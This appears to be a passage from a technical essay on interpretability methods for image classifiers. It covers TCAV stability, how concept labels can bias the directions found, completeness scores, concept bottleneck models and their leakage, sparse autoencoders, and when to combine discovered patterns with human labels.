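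The second possible source of instability is the gradient. A tiny change to an image can change the gradient a lot, and if v·g changes sign, the explanation reverses. Mikriukov and colleagues compared the ordinary gradient with the average gradient over 50 slightly noisy copies of each image. The sign of v·g differed in up to 10% of cases in the shallowest ResNet-50 layer and never in the deepest. Averaging the gradients is therefore worth the computing time in early layers but unnecessary in late ones.

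Local Concept Embeddings are noisier because each depends on one image. When Mikriukov and colleagues added barely visible noise to the images, with a standard deviation of 1% of the maximum brightness, the vectors from before and after had a correlation of at least 0.95 in the convolutional networks. With 10% noise, the correlation fell to between 0.58 and 0.71. A correlation of 0.58 is too low to rely on a single vector, although they call the vectors robust even at this noise level. Noise should affect clusters of many vectors less.

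### What the example images decide

A concept's direction can be stable across runs and still represent the wrong thing, because the classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of images. In 2023, Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that different labelled collections of images can produce very different explanations of the same network. The cosine between directions from different runs does not show this dependence, since every run uses the same collection.

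Suppose that one channel responds to stripes and another to dry grass. An engineer represents "stripes" with photographs of zebras, which have activations of (3, 3), and compares them with indoor photographs, which have activations of (0, 0). The concept's direction is then (0.71, 0.71). The gradient for the category "lion" is (−1, 2), because the stripe channel lowers the network's output for "lion" and the grass channel raises it. The dot product of the gradient and the direction is −0.71 + 1.42 = 0.71. This is positive, so the TCAV score is 1 and stripes appear to make the network more likely to predict "lion". If the engineer uses photographs of striped shirts instead, the activations are (3, 0), the direction is (1, 0), the dot product is −1 and the score falls to 0.

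Comparison with random directions would not expose this mistake, because the first direction does raise the score for "lion". The remedy is to vary everything except the concept. The examples should include striped shirts, fish and awnings as well as zebras, and the comparison images should include dry grass without stripes. Mikriukov and colleagues compare each concept with other concepts instead of random photographs, which is a harder test and helps for the same reason. Training a second direction on images from a different source is also sensible. If the two directions give opposite results, neither should go into a report.

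When a concept is defined by labelled examples, any inconsistency in the labels also carries over to the concept. Broden merges synonyms into one concept and combines the "left" and "right" versions of a part, so it cannot be used to test whether a network distinguishes a left leg from a right one. The mixed "truck" label had a similar effect.

### Labelling cost and concepts nobody listed

At one minute per mask, 60 masks for each of 20 concepts take 20 hours. That is a lot of work for a small team, but looking through 8,192 SAE patterns at the same rate would take 137 hours. TCAV takes less time because it needs no masks. Public collections already have labels for common objects. Labelling is much harder for specialised images, where only a doctor or an engineer can supply the labels, and for rare concepts, where finding 60 examples takes longer than marking them. Automatic labelling would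 help, though Mikriukov and colleagues warn that it may make the explanations less accurate.

The other limit is that a list of concepts may be incomplete, which is harder to fix with money. Bau and colleagues point out that a channel gets a low score if the concept it matches is missing from Broden, even if people would understand that concept at once. Their first-layer results show how common this can be. Any list could easily omit the basketball jerseys or a faint pixel pattern that people can't see. Even if all 20 concepts on a list pass every test, the network may still depend mostly on one that isn't listed.

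At the last layer, the completeness calculation from MCD can measure the size of this gap without identifying what is in it, because the calculation works for labelled directions as well as discovered ones. If the directions for all 20 concepts together cover only 0.3 of the squared length of a category's weight vector, the remaining 0.7 lies in directions that the listed concepts don't cover.

### Information that the network contains but does not use

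Schwalbe treats a successful concept detector as evidence only that a layer contains information about the concept. Later layers may ignore that information. For example, a network that classifies vehicles might carry a clear signal for rain because wet roads look different, even if the signal has no effect on its classifications.

TCAV is the standard answer to this objection, but its score counts only signs, so it can be high for a concept the network ignores. Suppose that the category's gradient is always (1, 0) and that rain lies along (0, 1), so the network ignores rain. The classifier learns the slightly inaccurate direction (0.02, 1). The product of the gradient and this direction is then 0.02 for every example, and the TCAV score is 1. If the 0.02 is an accident of training the classifier, other runs will give −0.02, and the problem will show up in the comparison with random directions.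 If it comes from the examples, perhaps because trucks are more common in the rainy photographs, it will appear in every run. The average product of 0.02 is a much better guide here than the score.

Gradients describe only very small changes. The removal test for unnamed patterns is more relevant, and it works just as well for named ones. If removing the rain pattern changes no more predictions than a random change does, the engineer can reasonably say that the network detects rain but does not use it.

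A detector can fail to find a concept that the network represents. The concept might be in another layer, or the activations might represent it nonlinearly, so that no linear classifier can detect it. In the tests of Local Concept Embeddings, fitting sometimes failed because the object was so small that its mask vanished after resizing. Before concluding that a network does not represent a concept, one should try several layers and check that the same procedure finds a concept of similar size that the network is known to represent.

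### Checking a safety requirement about pedestrians

Labels are the right starting point when people already know which concept they want to test. A safety engineer may need to know whether a pedestrian detector recognises heads and legs, whether a medical network responds to a ruler in the photograph, or whether skin colour affects a score. Discovery is the better choice when a network fails on certain images and nobody has a hypothesis about the cause.

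Heads and legs are good examples because a pedestrian detector doesn't output them, so ordinary accuracy figures don't measure how well it recognizes them. Lee and colleagues suggest turning such knowledge into testable rules, for instance that a head implies a person. An engineer could train a head detector on the network's activations and look for frames where it detects a head but the network detects no person.

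If the head detector fires in 400 frames and the network detects nobody in 12 of them, a 3% error rate in the detector could account for all 12, so someone has to check those frames. The ones that do show a head are valuable because the layer contained the evidence and the later layers failed to use it. That suggests a different repair than if the layer had never registered the head.

TCAV normally starts from a category's score, but an object that the detector missed has no score in the final output. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore use the raw predictions, which are the many boxes a detector proposes before it discards the doubtful ones. For a missed pedestrian, they pick the raw box that best overlaps the person's true position and calculate the gradient of its score for "person". The engineer can then see whether the head and legs raised that score, even though the detector discarded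 the box.

The test images matter more than the choice of method. If the heads in the examples all belong to adults facing the camera by day, the result doesn't show how well the detector would find the head of a child in a hood at night. The engineer should hold out separate sets for children, wheelchair users, people seen from behind and people far away, and report the head detector's recall for each. Average recall could be 95% even if recall for distant pedestrians were only 60%, provided they made up just a tenth of the images. Fitting one vector per image can help find groups that nobody thought to separate, as it did with near and distant cars.

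## Combining discovery with human labels

Testing a pedestrian detector with labelled heads can't reveal that it also relies on the shadow at a person's feet. A discovery run may return the shadow but no pattern for heads, so combining the two approaches can cover both. The main choice is when to use human judgement, because what people look at first affects what they notice later.

### Discover, name, then test

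For their 2023 stability study, Mikriukov and colleagues joined ICE, which factorises activations, to TCAV, which tests labelled concepts:

1. Cut about 2,700 people out of everyday photographs, leaving out small ones that would be hard to judge by eye.
2. Run ICE on three layers of YOLOv5, an object detector, with 10 patterns per layer.
3. Have someone look at the image patches behind each pattern and name the ones that make sense.
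4. Put the named patches into a pool of examples, along with any concepts that already have labels.
5. Train a TCAV direction for each concept in the pool and test it.

People judge the patterns at step 3, after the search but before the test. Inspecting 30 patterns takes perhaps half an hour. The pool also works for other networks, and the researchers reused it for two more detectors.

Three of the 30 patterns were kept: legs, head and torso. Some of the others were duplicates, because several concepts turned up in more than one layer. Anyone studying pedestrians would have listed these three in advance, so discovery reduced the labelling work but revealed nothing unexpected. An engineer looking for unexpected concepts could keep the unnamed patterns and measure how removing them changes the predictions.

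The final test is also fairly easy to pass, because ICE picked the patches for activating a particular direction in YOLOv5, and a classifier trained on them in the same layer will probably find a similar direction. Success in a different network is better evidence, as is success on photographs that someone labelled without having seen the pattern.

### Names from a vision-language model

Naming patterns by hand is practical for 30 patterns but not for 8,192. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues automated the naming in *Discover-then-Name* (2024). They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on image vectors from CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. They then compared each pattern's direction with the vectors for a long list of words and used the closest word as the pattern's name. A linear classifier made predictions from the named patterns. Human judgement enters only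 through the word list and the captions CLIP was trained on.

This shortcut isn't available for an ordinary ResNet-50, which has no word vectors in its latent space. The usual alternative is to show a pattern's prototype images to a vision-language model and ask what they have in common. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2025). The descriptions were good overall, but many were poor, especially for abstract patterns and ones not centred on an object, so the researchers corrected or replaced them. Automatic naming therefore tends to fail on the unfamiliar patterns, where people most need help.

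An automatic name can be wrong for several reasons:

- **There is always a closest word.** If a direction has a similarity of 0.21 to "fence", 0.20 to "net" and 0.19 to "cage", its name will be "fence". Even a random direction gets a name this way.
- **Words can be related when the things are not.** Schrodi and colleagues found a classifier that used "graduated cylinder" as a concept for recognising graduation caps. They suspect that the text vectors are close because both phrases contain a form of "graduate".
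- **The question can steer the answer.** Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, ask a language model to describe the features that help to identify each image's category, and then to summarise the descriptions. One of their top concepts for a Tibetan terrier is "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", but Tibetan terriers don't have stripes.
- **The name can describe the setting.** Klotz and colleagues warn that a pattern may match a concept only because of the background or of things that often appear with it. A pattern named "boat", for example, might really respond to water.

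One way to check a name is to test it against rival names. Suppose a model names a pattern "stripes". Someone who hasn't seen the prototype images collects pairs of photographs that differ mainly in whether they show stripes, and counts how often the striped one activates the pattern more. Chance would be 50%. If the result is 70% for striped and plain shirts but 95% for zebras and horses, "zebra" is a better name, or at least "stripes on an animal".

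Editing images is a second way to check a pattern's name. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the saw blade from a picture of a chainsaw, the similarity between the image's activations and their "saw blade" pattern fell from about 0.5 to 0.25. This drop supports the name, but half of the similarity remained. The remaining similarity could come from the rest of the saw, or most images could have a similarity of about 0.25 to this pattern. Measuring the similarity for pictures of unrelated things would show which explanation is correct.

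The naming model should also receive some random directions, mixed in with the discovered patterns, and have the option to answer "no common property". If it confidently names most of the random directions, people need to check its other names by hand.

### Test labelled concepts first, then search the remainder

The opposite order starts with the concepts people care about, measures how much of the network's performance they explain, and then runs discovery on what is left. Yeh, Kim and colleagues introduced a suitable measure in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). For each image, one calculates a score on every concept vector and discards the rest of the activations. A small additional network, g, learns to rebuild the activations from the scores alone, and the original network's remaining layers make a prediction from the result. The completeness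 score is

η = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy from guessing) / (accuracy of the original network − accuracy from guessing).

g is defined as the best possible function for the task, but in practice it is the best one that training finds, so the true completeness may be higher than the measured value.

Suppose a network sorts vehicles into 10 equally common categories with 90% accuracy, and 20 labelled concepts give 66%. Guessing gives 10%, so the concepts' completeness is η = (66 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.7. However, g can also extract useful information from meaningless directions. If 20 random directions give 42%, their completeness is 0.4, and the labelled concepts add only 0.3.

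Unlike MCD's η, which compares the lengths of weight vectors at the last layer, this score from Yeh and colleagues measures accuracy and works at any layer. But it compares predictions with the true labels, so predictions from the concept scores could be highly accurate and still contain different mistakes from the network's. Someone investigating the network's mistakes should also calculate how often the two sets of predictions agree.

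The full procedure is:

1. List the concepts that matter, label examples and train a concept vector for each.
2. Calculate η, along with its value for the same number of random directions.
3. Subtract from every activation vector the part that lies in the subspace spanned by the labelled directions.
4. Run a discovery method on the remainder.
5. Add the discovered patterns to the labelled concepts and calculate η again.
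6. Show people the patterns that raise it most.

If five discovered patterns raise the accuracy in the example from 66% to 82%, η rises from 0.7 to 0.9. Adding five random directions instead shows how much of this gain any extra directions would have produced.

People make judgements at steps 1 and 6. They then have fewer patterns to inspect, because the search no longer covers wheels and windows, which they already know about.

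Step 3 can create odd patterns if the labels are poor. In the earlier zebra example, one channel responded to stripes and another to dry grass, and the direction for "stripes", learned from photographs of zebras, was (0.71, 0.71). Subtracting that direction turns a striped shirt, (3, 0), into (1.5, −1.5) and a patch of grass, (0, 3), into (−1.5, 1.5). Discovery will then find a pattern for "stripes rather than grass", which comes from the bad label, not the network. The remainder also contains negative numbers, so discovery has to use an SAE or semi-NMF instead of ordinary NMF.

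A rare pattern may raise η too little to notice, so it is worth looking separately at the images that the network classifies correctly but the concept scores do not. If the network classifies some photographs correctly because of a photographer's watermark, they should be among these images.

### Train the network to predict through concepts

Instead of explaining a finished network, one can build a classifier that has to use concepts. A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two steps:

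ŷ = f(g(x)).

Here g turns the image x into one score per concept, and f calculates the prediction from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). In their medical example, g scores signs such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and f uses those scores to predict how severe the arthritis is. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that score and get a new prediction.

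They compared three ways of training the model. Independent training fits f to the true concept labels, sequential training fits it to the scores that g produces, and joint training fits both parts at once by reducing

prediction error + λ × concept error.

A small λ favours accurate predictions, and a large one keeps the scores close to the labels. All three versions had about the same prediction error as a standard network.

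The original design requires a lot of human judgement before training. The CUB collection of bird photographs has 5,994 training images and 312 attributes. Labelling every image for every attribute takes about 1.9 million yes-or-no answers, or 520 hours at one second each.

A fixed list of concepts may also leave out something the classifier needs. Sawada and Nakamura (2022) therefore added units without labels, which learn from the images whatever the labelled units don't cover. Other designs let some information bypass the bottleneck through a side channel. Both can improve accuracy, but the classifier may then rely mostly on the unlabelled part. Setting the unlabelled units to their average values tests this. If accuracy falls from 80% to 30%, for example, the named concepts explain much less of the classifier's behaviour than a reader would assume from a diagram of the model.

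### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a unit carries information that its name doesn't cover. For example, a unit called "wheel" might output 0.9 for the wheels of cars and 0.8 for the wheels of buses. Both values correctly indicate a wheel, but f can use the difference to tell cars from buses. If someone "corrects" a bus's score from 0.8 to 1, the prediction may change to "car".

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes several proposed causes. One is that the list of concepts is too short for the task, so training pushes the missing information into the existing units. This was Sawada and Nakamura's reason for adding unlabelled concepts. Another is that the concepts are entangled. The survey also describes an experiment in which researchers masked the part of an image that showed a concept, and bottleneck models still gave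 values for the hidden concept. This is a good test to repeat, though a model may infer the concept from the rest of the image, since a bird's head, for example, is a good clue to the colour of its belly.

Leakage can be severe when a vision-language model supplies the scores. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, compared bottlenecks whose scores came directly from CLIP with bottlenecks whose concept predictors had learned from labels. These results on CUB come from the larger of two CLIP vision transformers:

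| Model | Bird species correct | Attributes active per image | Active attributes that the labels confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores directly from CLIP | 83.2% | about 51 of 312 | 15% |
| Predictor trained on labels | 77.5% | about 11 of 312 | 54% |

A typical bird in this collection has about 32 of the 312 attributes, so attributes picked at random would be right about 10% of the time. The more accurate classifier was only slightly better than chance at describing the bird. Across all of the paper's own sparsity methods, the share of correct attributes was 15 to 20% with scores from CLIP and 33 to 54% with trained predictors. Some of the errors may come from the labels, since people don't always agree on whether a belly is grey or white, but both kinds of model were scored against the same labels.

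Fifty people then looked at the active concepts for 30 images each and rated how likely it was that the model had classified each image correctly. Their average trust in a model rose closely with its share of correct concepts (a correlation of 0.94) and tended to be lower for the more accurate models. So people notice when concepts don't fit an image, but they can't detect leakage through a correct concept, as with the wheel scores of 0.8 and 0.9.

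### Bottlenecks made from discovered patterns

Recent designs avoid most of the labelling by filling the bottleneck with patterns from a trained network. To convert a finished classifier, Schrodi and colleagues first run CRAFT, an NMF method, on its last layer, which gives 3,000 patterns for ImageNet. They then calculate the cosine similarity between each image's activations and every pattern, keep only the highest scores, and train a linear classifier on those. The resulting model uses an average of 42 patterns per ImageNet image, compared with 4,238 concepts for Label-free CBM, an earlier design that takes its concepts from a language model.

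The limit of 42 also reduces leakage. ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048 channels, so 3,000 random directions are enough to recover everything in an activation vector except its length. A classifier that uses all 3,000 scores can perform well even if the directions are meaningless. When Schrodi and colleagues allowed fewer active patterns, accuracy with random directions fell quickly, while accuracy with the discovered ones stayed high. This shows that the discovered directions are useful to the classifier, but not that people have named them correctly.

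Gong and colleagues use language models to name the patterns an SAE finds, score the names and discard the poor ones. They then choose a set of names whose CLIP text vectors rebuild the image vectors well, and predict from the rebuilt vectors. The final bottleneck therefore consists of directions for the names, which may differ from the SAE's patterns.

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that learns unlabelled concepts while its classifier trains. Each concept is either on or off, and has a list of 128 numbers that can describe it in more detail.

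| Method | Network and images | Standard classifier | Concept-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrodi's, from NMF | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.9% | 79.3% |
| | Inception-V3, ImageNet | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| | ResNet-18, birds | 76.7% | 75.0% |
| Discover-then-Name, from an SAE | CLIP ResNet-50, average of three collections | 77.0% | 74.5% |
| Gong's, from an SAE | CLIP ResNet-50, same three collections | 77.0% | 76.9% |
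| De Santis's, learned in training | ResNet-18, 200 everyday categories | 57.6% | 57.8% |
| | ResNet-18, birds | 68.0% | 60.5% |

The loss is usually small. De Santis and colleagues report a loss of less than 1 to 2%, but their detailed results show a loss of 7.4 percentage points on the birds.

Their result on the 200 everyday categories is impressive because the model has only 30 concepts. However, the 128 numbers behind each concept determine how much it counts towards each category. A concept that people call "vehicle" could therefore count towards "bus" in one image and "tractor" in another, depending on details the name doesn't capture. De Santis and colleagues present these details as a strength, and they do improve accuracy, but they also allow a lot of leakage.

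All three teams asked people to judge the results:

- Ten volunteers with a background in machine learning compared explanations from Schrodi's method and Label-free CBM, with 20 images each, and strongly preferred Schrodi's. The study showed names as well as pictures, and the team had edited or rewritten the poor automatic names, so it doesn't test automatic naming alone. The team also looked at 100 random patterns and judged 12 of them to be polysemantic.
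- De Santis and colleagues had 72 people answer 18 questions each about their concepts and those of an earlier method, BotCL. People found the intruder image up to 25 percentage points more often with the new method, and chose the image that completed a set up to 64 points more often. "Up to" refers to the most favourable comparisons.
- Gong and colleagues asked 39 volunteers to rate whether the concepts were visible, described the image and had a causal link to the prediction. Their full method scored higher than concepts from a language model that had not seen the images, and higher than their own method without the filter on names.

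Gong and colleagues tell the language model to give high scores only to concepts that are free of shortcuts such as descriptions of the background. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, this filter will tend to remove "grass" from the explanation. People may well find the remaining concepts more convincing, but an auditor needs to know that the network relies on grass.

A converted classifier is also a new model, and it may not behave like the original even if its accuracy is similar. Two classifiers with accuracies of 80.9% and 79.3% could disagree on almost 40% of images if they never made a mistake on the same one. The real figure is surely much lower, but anyone who uses the new model to explain the old one should measure it. *AnyBottle* (2026) ties the new model more closely to the existing one by keeping only the concepts needed to account for the existing model's behaviour.

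### Steer a sparse autoencoder with labels

An SAE learns thousands of patterns, but it may split a labelled concept across several of them or miss it. Klotz and colleagues compared SAE patterns with linear classifiers trained on labelled attributes. Even combinations of up to three patterns matched the attributes much less closely than the classifiers did. The image vectors therefore contain information about these concepts that the SAE doesn't separate into a few patterns.

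*AnyBottle* describes two methods from 2025, Concept-SAE and VL-SAE, that address this by aligning some of an SAE's patterns with chosen concepts during training. A simple loss for this purpose is

reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty + μ × label error.

The label error applies only to the reserved patterns. With 4,096 patterns and 20 labelled concepts, for example, the SAE would reserve 20 patterns and leave 4,076 for everything else. The human labels influence the SAE's training, but the network under study stays unchanged.

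μ must be high enough for the labels to have an effect, but if it is too high, a reserved pattern becomes an ordinary supervised classifier inside an SAE. Suppose a network has a single direction for spotted brown birds and no separate direction for spots. With enough labels, the reserved pattern may still learn to detect spots by combining other clues, and people will then mistake "spots" for one of the network's own concepts.

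To check whether the labels created the reserved pattern, the engineer can train a second SAE with μ = 0. If this SAE has a similar pattern, the labels mostly just named it. If several runs with μ = 0 produce nothing similar, the labels created the pattern or at least changed it substantially, and the engineer should test whether removing the pattern affects the network's predictions.

Klotz and colleagues also use labels, but without steering, by matching them to the patterns of a finished SAE. This can't force a concept into the SAE, so poor matches remain visible. For future work, they suggest changing the matched patterns and testing whether a classifier's predictions change as expected. For most purposes, I would try matching before steering, because it uses the same labels and leaves the discovered patterns unchanged.

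### Which combination to use

| Combination | Labelling effort | Ability to surprise | Risk of forcing a familiar name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover, name, test | Low: minutes per pattern, plus photographs to check each name | High, if people keep the unnamed patterns | High with automatic names, lower if people can answer "I can't tell" |
| Labels first, then the remainder | Medium: about 60 examples per concept | Fairly high, but only outside the labelled directions | Low, because known concepts don't compete for the remaining patterns |
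| Concept bottleneck with labels | Very high: every concept in every training image | Low, except through unlabelled units | High, because leakage hides behind correct names |
| Concept bottleneck from discovered patterns | Low | Medium, since filters may remove the strangest patterns | High if a language model supplies the names |
| SAE steered with labels | Medium | Medium, from the free patterns | High for the reserved patterns |

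Starting with labels makes the most sense for an audit. An auditor usually has a written requirement, such as that a medical network must not rely on a ruler in the photograph, and has to report on that concept whether or not discovery finds it. The completeness score then indicates how much the list of concepts leaves unexplained. A converted bottleneck is a poor substitute because it is a different model from the one in use. If the developer can still choose the model, a bottleneck trained on labels may be worth its drawbacks, especially where an expert will check and correct individual predictions.

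Debugging usually starts from failures that nobody can explain, so it is better to discover patterns first. An engineer can run the search on the misclassified images together with similar ones that the network got right, and look for patterns that are much stronger in the failures. Rough names are good enough at this stage. Once a pattern looks like the cause, the engineer can check its name with 60 labelled photographs, which takes less work than collecting new training data to fix the wrong problem.

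Giving a pattern a familiar name can hide a scientific discovery. A pathologist who calls a pattern "inflammation" may stop investigating it, even if the network responds to some other tissue change that often occurs with inflammation. Labels are still useful for ruling out patterns that known factors explain, including differences between scanners and hospitals. Researchers should then refer to the remaining patterns by number until someone has tested them on new patients. If pattern 17 still predicts the outcome in those patients and no known concept accounts for it, researchers should investigate it in a laboratory experiment before naming it.
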